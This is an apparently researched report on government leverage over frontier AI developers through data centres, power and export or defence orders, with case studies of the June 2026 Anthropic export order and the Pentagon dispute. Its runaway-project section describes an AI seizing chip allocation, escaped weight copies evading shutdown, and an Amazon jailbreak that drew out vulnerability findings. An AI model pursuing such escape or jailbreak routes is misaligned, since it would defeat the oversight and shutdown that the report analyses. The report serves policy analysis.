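# Government leverage over frontier AI developers through physical infrastructure

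## What a frontier AI project runs on and how a state could stop it

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. It does this work in warehouses full of specialised chips, and the largest warehouses draw as much electricity as a city. Each warehouse stands on some state's territory, and the companies that supply its chips, power and land are subject to government authority. Governments have used this kind of leverage on other industries, by seizing steel mills and closing cryptocurrency mines. In June 2026, a US export-control order took two Anthropic models offline. It is less clear whether such leverage would work fast enough, and keep working, against a developer whose AI was improving out of control.

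### One project from chip factory to running model

Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude models, does part of its work on a campus near New Carlisle, Indiana, that uses Trainium2 chips. Amazon designs these chips, and they are made in Taiwan. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that its dependence on Taiwan's advanced chip factories, above all those of Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), was a significant vulnerability. Taiwan's government has direct authority over those factories. The United States has indirect leverage because chipmakers rely on American software and machines, and US export rules apply to that technology abroad.

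Amazon still owns the chips after they reach Indiana. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, a profile of the site, lists Amazon as owner and Anthropic as user. Federal law binds both companies. Indiana and its local authorities have a say over land, air pollution and the retail supply of electricity; the next fourteen buildings, for instance, need an air-quality permit. The site draws power from the grid and has backup generators beside the buildings. Anthropic contributes the model weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. The weights aren't tied to one location, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model.

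A US government that wanted to act against Anthropic could therefore target Amazon or a utility as well as Anthropic itself. It would also have to target several others, because Anthropic rents from Google, Microsoft and SpaceX too. New Carlisle belongs to Project Rainier, an Amazon computing cluster that *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude* (Albergotti, 2025) describes as spread over three states. The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom's most vital resource* cites two people with knowledge of the company's plans who expected it to have more than 3.5 gigawatts (GW) of computing power in 2026 and to aim for double that in 2027. If the 3.5 GW figure measures the same thing as the estimates for single sites, New Carlisle, the second-largest AI data centre in the world, holds about 30% of Anthropic's total.

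Epoch AI, a research institute, bases these estimates on satellite images, permits and company statements. It measures each site's IT power, the electrical capacity of the computing hardware alone, and its compute, the processing power of its chips. It expresses compute as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip.

| Site | State | Owner of the chips | IT power | Compute (H100 equivalents) |
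|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | Tennessee | SpaceX | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle | Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Texas | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus | Ohio | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Georgia | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 |

San Diego, for comparison, draws about 800 megawatts (MW) on average. The order of the largest sites changes quickly. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, dated 6 November, still puts New Carlisle ahead, with Colossus 2 at 946 MW, but projects 2,263 MW for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin in 2028. Epoch reckons that about 80% of its IT power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Cooling and other overhead add 20 to 50% to a site's peak demand, while idle time and maintenance hold average use to 60–80% of capacity.

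Ownership differs from site to site, and so do the parties a government would need to contact. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia designed the chips at Abilene, Oracle owns them, Crusoe constructed the buildings and OpenAI uses the site. At Colossus 2, SpaceX owns the hardware and develops AI models itself, so there may be no separate landlord to order to act. Anthropic has moved partway toward that arrangement. It now buys chips directly from Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom for sites that other firms build and operate, according to The Indian Express.

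Colossus 2 also has sources of power besides the grid. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility, recently connected the site, and Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, says the link will bring almost a gigawatt, a figure that TVA has not confirmed. Skidmore (2026), in *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX's 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center*, reports that SpaceX also holds a permit from Mississippi, just across the state line, for 41 gas turbines with a combined capacity of 1.2 GW. That is between two-thirds and four-fifths of the site's peak demand, based on Epoch's range for overhead. Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute* counted 89 turbines on the campus, with a combined capacity of about 2.5 GW, plus 1,377 large batteries. If TVA cut the connection, SpaceX could therefore keep most of Colossus 2 running within its permit,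 and perhaps all of it by exceeding the permit. To shut down the site, a government would also have to stop the turbines or their gas supply.

The Abilene site can supply less of its own power. Cleanview, which tracks data-centre projects, puts Abilene's on-site turbines at an initial 360 MW, less than half of the site's IT power.

### Slowing a project and stopping it

A government can restrict what a project is about to receive or act on what it already has. If it withholds new chips, building permits or grid interconnection (the permission and equipment to draw power from the public network), the project grows more slowly, but the chips already installed keep running. To stop the developer from using those chips, the government has to cut their power, bar the developer's access, seize them or destroy them. Barring access is the most precise option when the developer rents its computing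 capacity. Amazon, for example, could lock Anthropic out of its servers without switching them off. The crudest option is destruction, as when Iranian drones struck three Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain on 1 March 2026. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) calls this the first publicly confirmed military attack on AI-capable data centres.

If a project's compute would otherwise triple in a year, a government that blocked all new chips for six months would leave it with about 58% of the compute it would have had. Tripling in a year is close to the recent pace of the largest sites. Epoch AI calculates that the record for compute in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3 times a year. At a steady rate, a project that triples its compute in a year multiplies it by about 1.73, the square root of 3,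 in six months. The blocked project would still have 1 unit of compute instead of 1.73, which is 58%. If deliveries then resumed at the old pace, it would stay six months behind, with 58% of the compute it would have had, until it found a way to catch up.

For a cut-off of *m* months, the share is 3 to the power of −*m*/12. A year leaves 33%, one month leaves 91% and two weeks leave 96%. These shares are relative to where the project would have been without the cut-off, and the project has lost nothing compared with the day of the order.

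A complete power cut at New Carlisle, by contrast, would take that site from 1,037 MW to zero as soon as the generators ran out of fuel. It would not affect Anthropic's other sites, which hold about 70% of the company's compute by the estimate above. Stopping a single campus can therefore leave a developer with a larger share of the compute it would otherwise have had than a long chip cut-off would. But the power cut works at once, and a government can repeat it at the next site.

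Real growth also comes in steps. The latest two buildings at New Carlisle began operating around October 2026, and Epoch expects the next fourteen in March 2028. A six-month halt in chip deliveries starting in December 2026 would end long before those buildings were ready, and it might not slow the site's growth if Amazon could still get the chips in time.

Withholding grid connections has a similar weakness, because developers can generate their own power. They already face long waits for power, even without a government trying to restrain them. American Security Project cites an estimate that 60% of the data-centre capacity planned for 2027 was at a standstill in May 2026, and names limited power supply as the biggest constraint on construction. Developers have responded by buying generators. Cybernews' *SpaceX and Anthropic are turning to gas to power AI* cites a Financial Times report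 that Anthropic took over commitments for 1.7 GW of Caterpillar generators for around $3.4 billion. Across the industry, Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 GW of planned gas capacity that would serve data centres directly. Much of that may never be built, but whatever is built will make refusing or cutting off a grid connection less effective.

### Runaway projects

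A runaway project is an AI project whose systems improve so fast, or escape their developer's control so far, that outsiders would want it stopped within days or weeks. Chip controls would do little on that timescale. By the calculation above, two weeks without deliveries would leave a project with 4% less compute than it would have had. The effect would be even smaller if the project didn't need new chips, and there are two reasons why it may not.

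Developers use the same hardware for training and for inference, which means running a finished model to get answers or actions from it. In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) said that it was using over one million Trainium2 chips to train and serve Claude. A developer that wanted to move faster, or an AI system that had gained control of how chips are allocated, could move chips from serving customers to research. If customers use half of the chips (the real split is not public), moving that half would double the compute available for research overnight. Compute that triples each year through new deliveries doubles in about seven and a half months, so this one reallocation would make up for a chip cut-off of that length.

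The second is that better methods get more out of each chip. If AI systems do the research that finds those methods, the improved systems can find the next ones, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Anthropic is openly aiming at something like it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi reads the company's prospectus as making "closing the loop" its core business plan, and as claiming that it will lose to rivals if it doesn't do so. Even if correct, this reading doesn't show that the loop can close on a fixed stock of chips.

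There is a decent argument that a project cut off from new chips would slow down by itself. AI research uses computing power for experiments, and progress will slow if each improvement takes more experiments than the last. Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, told a Group of 20 event in September that finding enough computing power was "very clearly the bottleneck for all of our progress". His remark doesn't settle the question, because he was also talking about a shortage of power and labour to meet customers' demand. The answer depends on whether, with the same hardware, software gains arrive faster than they become harder to find. A government that planned around chip controls would be assuming that they don't, and would find out whether it was right during the emergency.

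The case for stopping the chips is stronger, but a developer could still run its model elsewhere from a copy of the weights. Training a frontier model takes a very large cluster, while running one copy takes a small fraction of that. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk drive. Copies of Claude must already exist in many places, since Anthropic trains and runs it on Amazon, Google and Nvidia chips. American Security Project recommends that operators of important systems spread them over data centres in one region or hundreds of miles apart, so that the service survives the loss of a building. The same design would keep a service running if a government closed a single site such as New Carlisle.

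If a copy of the model left the developer's control, the state would have to find it. Epoch AI's public database covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute in September 2026 (*AI data centers*), and smaller sites are the hardest to find. For sites abroad, it may also be unclear whose police could go in. Losing the big clusters would still hurt a runaway project, because a copy on a few rented machines could not train a successor at full scale. But the copy could keep acting and wait for more chips.

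### Five steps between a problem and a shutdown

Even a government with the right power needs time to use it. Five things have to happen, and if a project is running away, the government has days or weeks in total for all five.

1. The state learns of the problem. Satellites are good at showing construction, and Epoch often works out a site's capacity from its visible cooling equipment. They reveal nothing about what the software inside is doing, and one data centre can run many jobs for several users. The news has to come from the developer, its landlord, an inspector or a victim.

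2. The state decides what to do. Somebody has to have the job. American Security Project found that no US federal agency is responsible for leading a national response when data centres come under attack, because they are not among the sixteen sectors that the government designates as critical infrastructure. A developer losing control of its own system fits existing responsibilities even less neatly.

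3. The state issues an order, and for this it needs a legal power that fits. The legal memorandum *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* ranks the American candidates and puts the Defense Production Act first, a Korean War law that lets the president put government orders ahead of private ones and direct some industrial supply. In theory officials could use it to steer chips away from developers who failed to meet safety conditions. No president had used that part of the law since the end of the Cold War when the memorandum appeared, and Congress had renewed the Act only until September 2025. Export controls come second. Under these the Commerce Department can send a single company a private "is-informed" letter, which tells it that a named action now needs a licence.

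4. The recipient obeys. How quickly this happens depends on who receives the order and on what they can physically switch off. A request without legal force would run into contracts. SpaceX and Anthropic can each end Anthropic's rental on 90 days' written notice, but only after initial periods that run to January and March 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres*. On those terms a SpaceX that wanted to evict Anthropic in December 2026 would have had to wait until about April 2027 to end the first agreement and until about June to end the last.

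5. The state checks that the recipient has obeyed and keeps the order in force. The dispute over the gas turbines at Memphis gives some idea of how long this can take. In February 2026 environmental and civil rights groups gave notice that they would sue over 27 turbines that allegedly had no permits. The company then obtained its permit for 41, and by July it had reportedly agreed to remove 69 over the following year. Mississippi is letting it run the extra ones in the meantime, until July 2027, some seventeen months after the notice. Nobody treated this as an emergency, and an emergency order would presumably move faster. On the other hand, gas turbines are enormous, noisy and visible from the air, and an inspector who wants to know whether they are running can go and look. Checking that a developer has deleted every copy of a file is a much harder job.

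## The June 2026 export-control order against two Anthropic models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. By Friday night it had switched both off for all customers worldwide, because the US Commerce Department had ordered it to keep them from foreigners. A Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) called this the most significant US intervention so far in an AI company's operations. The government made its demand by letter, without using physical force or going near a data centre, and withdrew it 18 days later.

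### From launch to shutdown

Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, as Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The model is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic gave the less restricted version, Mythos, only to trusted members of Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that do defensive cybersecurity. Fable, the public version, came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like hacking.

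Anthropic tested Fable's safeguards with US officials, the UK's AI Security Institute and private firms in the weeks before the launch. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). On 2 June, a week before the launch, President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models. It set up a voluntary framework in which developers can offer their most capable models to the government for up to 30 days before release, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). The White House had deliberately kept any licensing regime out of the order, according to Axios's *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), but Anthropic needed a licence ten days after the signing.

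Amazon prompted the order. Its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get around its safeguards. Using it, they got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon invests in Anthropic and owns data centers that Anthropic uses. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, personally called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials about the jailbreak, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026).

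Accounts differ on how much warning Anthropic received. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, summarising Politico's reporting, says senior officials spent around 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to take the model down voluntarily. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source at the company who said the government called at 1 pm Eastern on Friday 12 June and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. The article also reports an official's claim that talks had already gone on for hours by then. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took part in three calls that day, according to The AI Daily Brief. He asked for more time and information and would not commit to withdrawing the model.

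Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 pm, and users had lost access to Fable by about 10 pm. The formal order worked in under five hours, after a request had failed. The whole affair took about nine hours if it began with the 1 pm call.

Lutnick's order barred foreign nationals from using the two models without a licence, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. It did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but it took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so the company shut off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

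### Two accounts of the danger

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar and now co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, made the administration's case the next day. He said a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had broken the barrier between the consumer model and the cyber capabilities of Mythos. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes him as claiming that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Sacks, officials asked Amodei to fix the flaw or pull the model, Amodei refused, and they reluctantly turned to export controls. Officials also cited a National Security Agency review of Amazon's findings as proof of the danger, according to The AI Daily Brief.

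Other officials gave different reasons. Lutnick wrote of the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia and other countries of concern would use the models. An unnamed official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks. A patch to Fable would meet Sacks's condition but not this one. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) also reports a concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too close to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company.

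Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the evening of the order, described a technique that amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The technique turned up a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known. When Anthropic later ran the same tasks on other models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Every model it tried on the one exploit could reproduce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's small models.

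Anthropic ran that comparison itself, with hundreds of millions of users at stake, so the result needs outside support, and there is some. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported that Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, saw a copy of Amazon's findings and described prompts meant for defensive work. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. Anthropic says that researchers at the Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), later examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The government has not published its evidence.

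As far as outsiders can judge, the finding that triggered the order looks minor, but the officials' broader worry was more reasonable. Xander Davies of the UK's AI Security Institute wrote in June that his team had built a jailbreak within hours of getting access to Fable, and that after two more days of work it sometimes allowed several malicious steps in a row. Anthropic still maintained that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of attacks. But it did not dispute the capabilities the safeguards were meant to restrict, and described Mythos 5 as better at exploiting software than all but the most skilled human experts.

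### How an is-informed letter works

Under US export law, companies normally check whether their product is on a control list and whether the destination requires a licence. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs these controls, can bypass the list by sending a company an is-informed letter. The licence requirement takes effect when the company receives the letter, and the department doesn't have to publish a draft rule for comment first.

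The department usually sends such letters in narrower cases. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026), it has written fairly regularly to American chip companies about Chinese customers who might be involved in weapons of mass destruction, and the letters often come before a public restriction.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the Anthropic order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but they do not have to approve a letter that imposes a licence requirement, as S&P Global (2026) reported from the hearing.

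Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get an "individually-validated license", which the department grants case by case, before exporting the models "to any destination worldwide". The requirement also covered re-exports from one foreign country to another, transfers within a foreign country, and "deemed exports", in which somebody releases controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States. The law treats such a release as an export to that person's home country. The requirement worked as a ban until the department granted a licence. Anthropic had to apply through BIS's online portal, and the requirement would stand until the bureau replaced or rescinded it, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Lutnick threatened prompt criminal and civil penalties for violations.

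He gave two legal grounds:

- **Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.** Under this provision the Commerce Department may set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the power before.
- **Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations**, the detailed rules under that Act. Here BIS may tell a person that an item needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk of its reaching a "military-intelligence end use" or "end user", roughly the intelligence arm of a foreign military. The section concerns a defined set of countries, among them China, Russia and Venezuela.

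### Why lawyers doubted it

Most of the criticism concerned the word "export". Fable's users send prompts and receive answers, while the weights, architecture and code stay on servers that Anthropic controls. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that calling this a release of the technology is a considerable stretch. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. BIS had also long held that remote use of cloud software isn't an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give BIS power over remote access. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reads the bill as a sign that legislators thought BIS lacked that power.

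One possible answer for the government was distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the replies. If that can copy much of a model's ability, then giving someone access starts to look like handing over the technology. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The Harvard essay responds by comparing distillation to reverse engineering ordinary software. People can, with difficulty, work backwards from a finished program to its source code, but the regulations still don't treat giving a foreigner the finished program as a deemed export.

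Rozenshtein, a law professor at Minnesota, thought the government had at least a plausible framework, and raised a different argument. The rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items. A model's answer that helped someone use a hacking tool might fit that definition, and the user plainly receives the answer. But Lutnick had applied the licence requirement to the models, regardless of what they were answering. To justify a ban on all foreign access this way, the government would have to show that Fable's filters were too weak to separate dangerous answers from the rest, which the two sides disputed.

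The order's breadth was a separate problem. It used a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia to cut off Canadians, British hospitals and a Frenchman working in San Francisco. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking ability gave the fear of diversion some factual basis, but considered it unprecedented to impose a worldwide duty covering every foreign person on these grounds.

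On 18 June, four House members from both parties wrote to Lutnick to ask whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that section 4817 requires before it identifies an emerging technology to control. They also asked whether it had tested competing models against the same standard, and set a deadline of 26 June for a reply. Rep. Liccardo's office published the letter as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026).

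The order had a stronger legal basis for restricting the model weights, which Rozenshtein calls the cleanest fit for export law because they are the technology itself. If a court had accepted the objections about remote access, it might still have upheld a narrower order that barred Anthropic from sending the weights abroad or giving foreign employees access to them. Ordinary customers would then have regained access to Fable.

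### Withdrawal, and a lawsuit without a ruling

No court decided whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, a US company that had built its product on Fable and has employees in Canada, sued the federal government in Washington on 23 June. It asked the judge to vacate the order and signalled it would also seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). Legion argued that the government had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act, and that Fable and its outputs were "informational materials", which Congress has shielded from control under a separate sanctions law.

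Legion dropped its suit, *Legion LegalTech v. United States*, once access returned. Diana Shutzer, one of its lawyers, still described the issue as "whether a federal agency can shut off commercial AI infrastructure without warning" in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The case did not resolve that question. Anthropic, which had the most to gain from an answer, complied with the order and negotiated.

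The talks went on almost daily, and the government gave way in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had made "significant progress" and that certain trusted partners could have Mythos 5 without a licence. An annex to the letter listed more than 100 US companies and agencies as partners. The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own, but it did not extend to Fable. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported from the letter's text that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

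On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable was available again the next day. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. The department could reimpose the restrictions if the company broke these commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that, by the company's own figures, blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it blocks more harmless coding requests too.

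The government kept some influence after the controls ended. Anthropic was still coordinating with officials over which foreign Glasswing partners would get Mythos. On the day of the partial release, OpenAI launched its GPT-5.6 models to only a small group of partners at the government's request, although there was no public order against the company. It is hard to know whether the Anthropic letter made OpenAI more willing to agree, though everyone involved must have had it in mind. At the July hearing, a congressman asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

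### What the order left running

The order's wording, as reported by Bloomberg and HEAL Security, required a licence only for disseminating the model to a foreign place or a foreign person. It did not cover most of what a developer's systems do on its own chips, which is where the danger from a runaway project would come from.

| Activity | Effect of the 12 June order |
|---|---|
| Foreign customers using Fable or Mythos | Licence needed |
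| American customers using them | No restriction, but Anthropic cut them off as well |
| Anthropic's foreign employees using them | Licence needed until 26 June for Mythos and 30 June for Fable |
| Anthropic's American employees using them | No restriction |
| Sending the weights abroad | Licence needed |
| Keeping the weights, or copying them between US data centres | No restriction, if no foreign person gained access |
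| Training a new model in the US | No restriction |

"American" here includes lawful permanent residents, whom the regulations do not count as foreign persons. The last two rows are inferences from what the order covered, since Lutnick is not reported to have mentioned training or storage. Anthropic kept working on the system while the order was in force, including by training the new classifier.

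If Mythos 5 had been writing the code for its own successor at New Carlisle that Friday, Anthropic could have complied fully with the letter and let the work continue. The model is not a foreign person, and Anthropic knows which of its employees are foreign nationals. It shut out all its customers because it couldn't make that distinction among them. The order might even have done some harm, because the foreign employees who lost access could have included people who monitored or repaired the model. Rozenshtein raised this concern about the researchers needed to fix the jailbreak.

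An order that takes away a developer's customers can also free up its chips for research. In June this probably mattered little, because users could go back to older Claude models that run on the same hardware. It would matter more if an order covered everything a developer sold.

An order like this would be more useful against a different danger, a model that was already causing harm through its users or the outside systems they had connected it to. Cutting off access stops that harm as long as every copy runs under the developer's control. It would not stop a copy that had escaped, because there would be no operator to comply with the order.

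The government's speed also depended on Fable being a public product. Amazon had access to it and a reason to test it, and told officials within three days of the launch. If a developer kept its best model for internal research, no outside company would be in that position. The June executive order would not fill the gap, since it is voluntary and concerns models on their way to release. Fable's public release also made compliance easy to check, because millions of people noticed at about 10 pm that it was gone. If Anthropic had instead promised to stop an internal training run, confirming that would have required an inspection.

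Amodei turned down the request to withdraw the model but complied with the order on the evening it came, while publicly calling it a misunderstanding. Anthropic had good reasons to comply. Apart from the penalties, it had just filed for a share listing, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that open hostility with the administration could have hindered the listing. A developer that thought it was days from a decisive lead over its rivals might be more willing to risk a fine. If Anthropic had refused, Lutnick could not have shut off access himself. He could have written to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also offered Fable through their clouds, or gone to the Justice Department, but either would have taken longer than an evening.

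Lutnick acted without interagency review or public notice, and by Anthropic's account his letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Lawyers disliked these features, but they made the order fast. In a two-week emergency, a weak legal basis might not matter much, because courts may not rule in time. The first lawsuit came 11 days after the letter, and the order was gone a week after that. The order's narrow scope would matter immediately, because it did not stop the computing itself. To do that, the government would have needed some other power, and perhaps to use it on the companies that owned the chips.

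## The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic

On 27 February 2026, more than three months before the administration's June export order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared that nobody who did business with the US military could do business with Anthropic. As written, the ban would have applied to the companies that own the chips Anthropic uses. The dispute was over two limits in a contract, and nobody claimed that an AI system was out of control. A judge blocked the ban after 27 days, and government lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed it. A narrower ban, which keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's own work, was still in force in late November.

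### From two contract terms to a blacklist

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The usage policy for the Pentagon's version prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human making the decision. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked the model and had no technical means of enforcing the policy, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which gives the fullest account of the dispute. The Pentagon did not treat the limits as a danger at the time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

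That autumn the Pentagon asked for new terms that would let it use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei told Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the talks, that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous weapons. He also argued that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing laws were not written to address. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

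Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 pm that Friday to accept. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk and shut it out of government work, or use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to make it serve the Pentagon without the limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the label would have treated Anthropic as a threat to national security and the Act would have treated it as essential to national security.

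Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. At 3:47 pm on Friday, before the deadline, President Trump posted that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as the Pentagon. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to apply the label and that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

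### The Defense Production Act, to compel or to stop

Hegseth never invoked the DPA, so its reach is still disputed. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, thought Hegseth probably had Title I in mind, which covers priority orders. The Pentagon routinely uses these to have its orders, including those for software, filled before other customers' orders. Under such an order, Anthropic would have had to handle military requests first, with the same Claude that everyone else gets.

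Title I also lets the president make a company accept a contract it is capable of fulfilling and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks national defence requires. Officials used the allocation power to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War, and the Trump and Biden administrations used it to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic. It has otherwise rarely been used since the 1950s, according to James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court whom Rozenshtein cites.

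Lawyers disagree over whether the government can force a company to make something it does not already make. The Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security have adopted the broad reading, under which it can. Baker argues for a narrow reading, under which it cannot, because Congress would have had to grant such a power clearly and did not. The regulations partly support him, because a company may turn down an order for an item it does not supply unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise.

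A lot depended on whether Claude without the two limits was a new product. The government could have argued that the model was the same and only the terms of sale would change. Anthropic could have replied that it sold Claude without those limits to no one. Rozenshtein thought the breadth of the allocation power arguably favoured the government on this point. An order to retrain Claude to stop refusing certain tasks would have been harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product and a company's choices about training may count as protected speech.

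Hegseth wanted more use of Claude, so nobody in February was asking whether the Act could be used to shut down a developer. Its wording does give a government some basis for doing so, since allocating a resource to some users denies it to others. If chips count as materials and data centres as facilities, the president could allocate a developer's share to other users, or let the developer keep it only if it halted a training run. The memorandum on existing authorities described earlier contains a similar idea.

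On a narrow reading, allocation means distributing scarce goods so that defence production gets enough. An order that left the chips at New Carlisle idle would not distribute them to anyone. A court might also apply the major questions doctrine, under which judges are sceptical when officials claim vast powers from vague language. Three justices had relied on it that month, when the Supreme Court struck down Trump's emergency tariffs.

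The narrow reading looks stronger against a plain order to stop, but a government might not need to issue one. It could place a priority order with Amazon for the whole capacity of New Carlisle, and Amazon would have to serve that order before it served Anthropic. Officials would need a real defence use for the chips and would have to place similar orders with Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, but they would be using the best-established power in the Act. Defying an order under the Act can bring criminal penalties, so Rozenshtein expected Anthropic to comply with any order under protest and ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which judges can sometimes grant within days. All of this assumes that the Act is still in force, and the extension that covered the dispute ran only through September 2026.

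### Two procurement laws and a ban on all business

Anthropic received Hegseth's formal notices on 4 March. He used two procurement laws that allow the government to exclude a supplier whose products might compromise its computer systems.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
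| Notice to the company | None required by the statute | 30 days and a chance to reply, but Hegseth claimed urgency and acted at once |
| Where Anthropic sued | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Position in late November 2026 | Judge struck the label down on 27 August | Court upheld the label on 25 September; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

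Officials had publicly used the powers behind Anthropic's designation only once before, against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties, according to *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System* (Endrias and Rozenshtein, 2026). Endrias and Rozenshtein knew of no American company that had received the designation before Anthropic.

The notices were much narrower than Hegseth's post. They shut Anthropic out of Pentagon purchasing, and on 5 March the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude from their systems. He also told them to write the ban into contractors' agreements. The ban covers contractors' work for the Pentagon, but it is unclear where that work ends. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* gives the example of an accounting tool that runs on Claude and indirectly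 supports military work, and suggests that some contractors may drop Anthropic's products entirely to be safe.

The post covered a contractor's whole business, so a military supplier could neither buy from Anthropic nor sell to it. Endrias and Rozenshtein pointed out that Amazon and Google, which provide Anthropic's cloud computing, are also major Pentagon contractors, so Anthropic would have lost the compute it needs to operate. Any chip company with military customers would also have had to choose between them and Anthropic.

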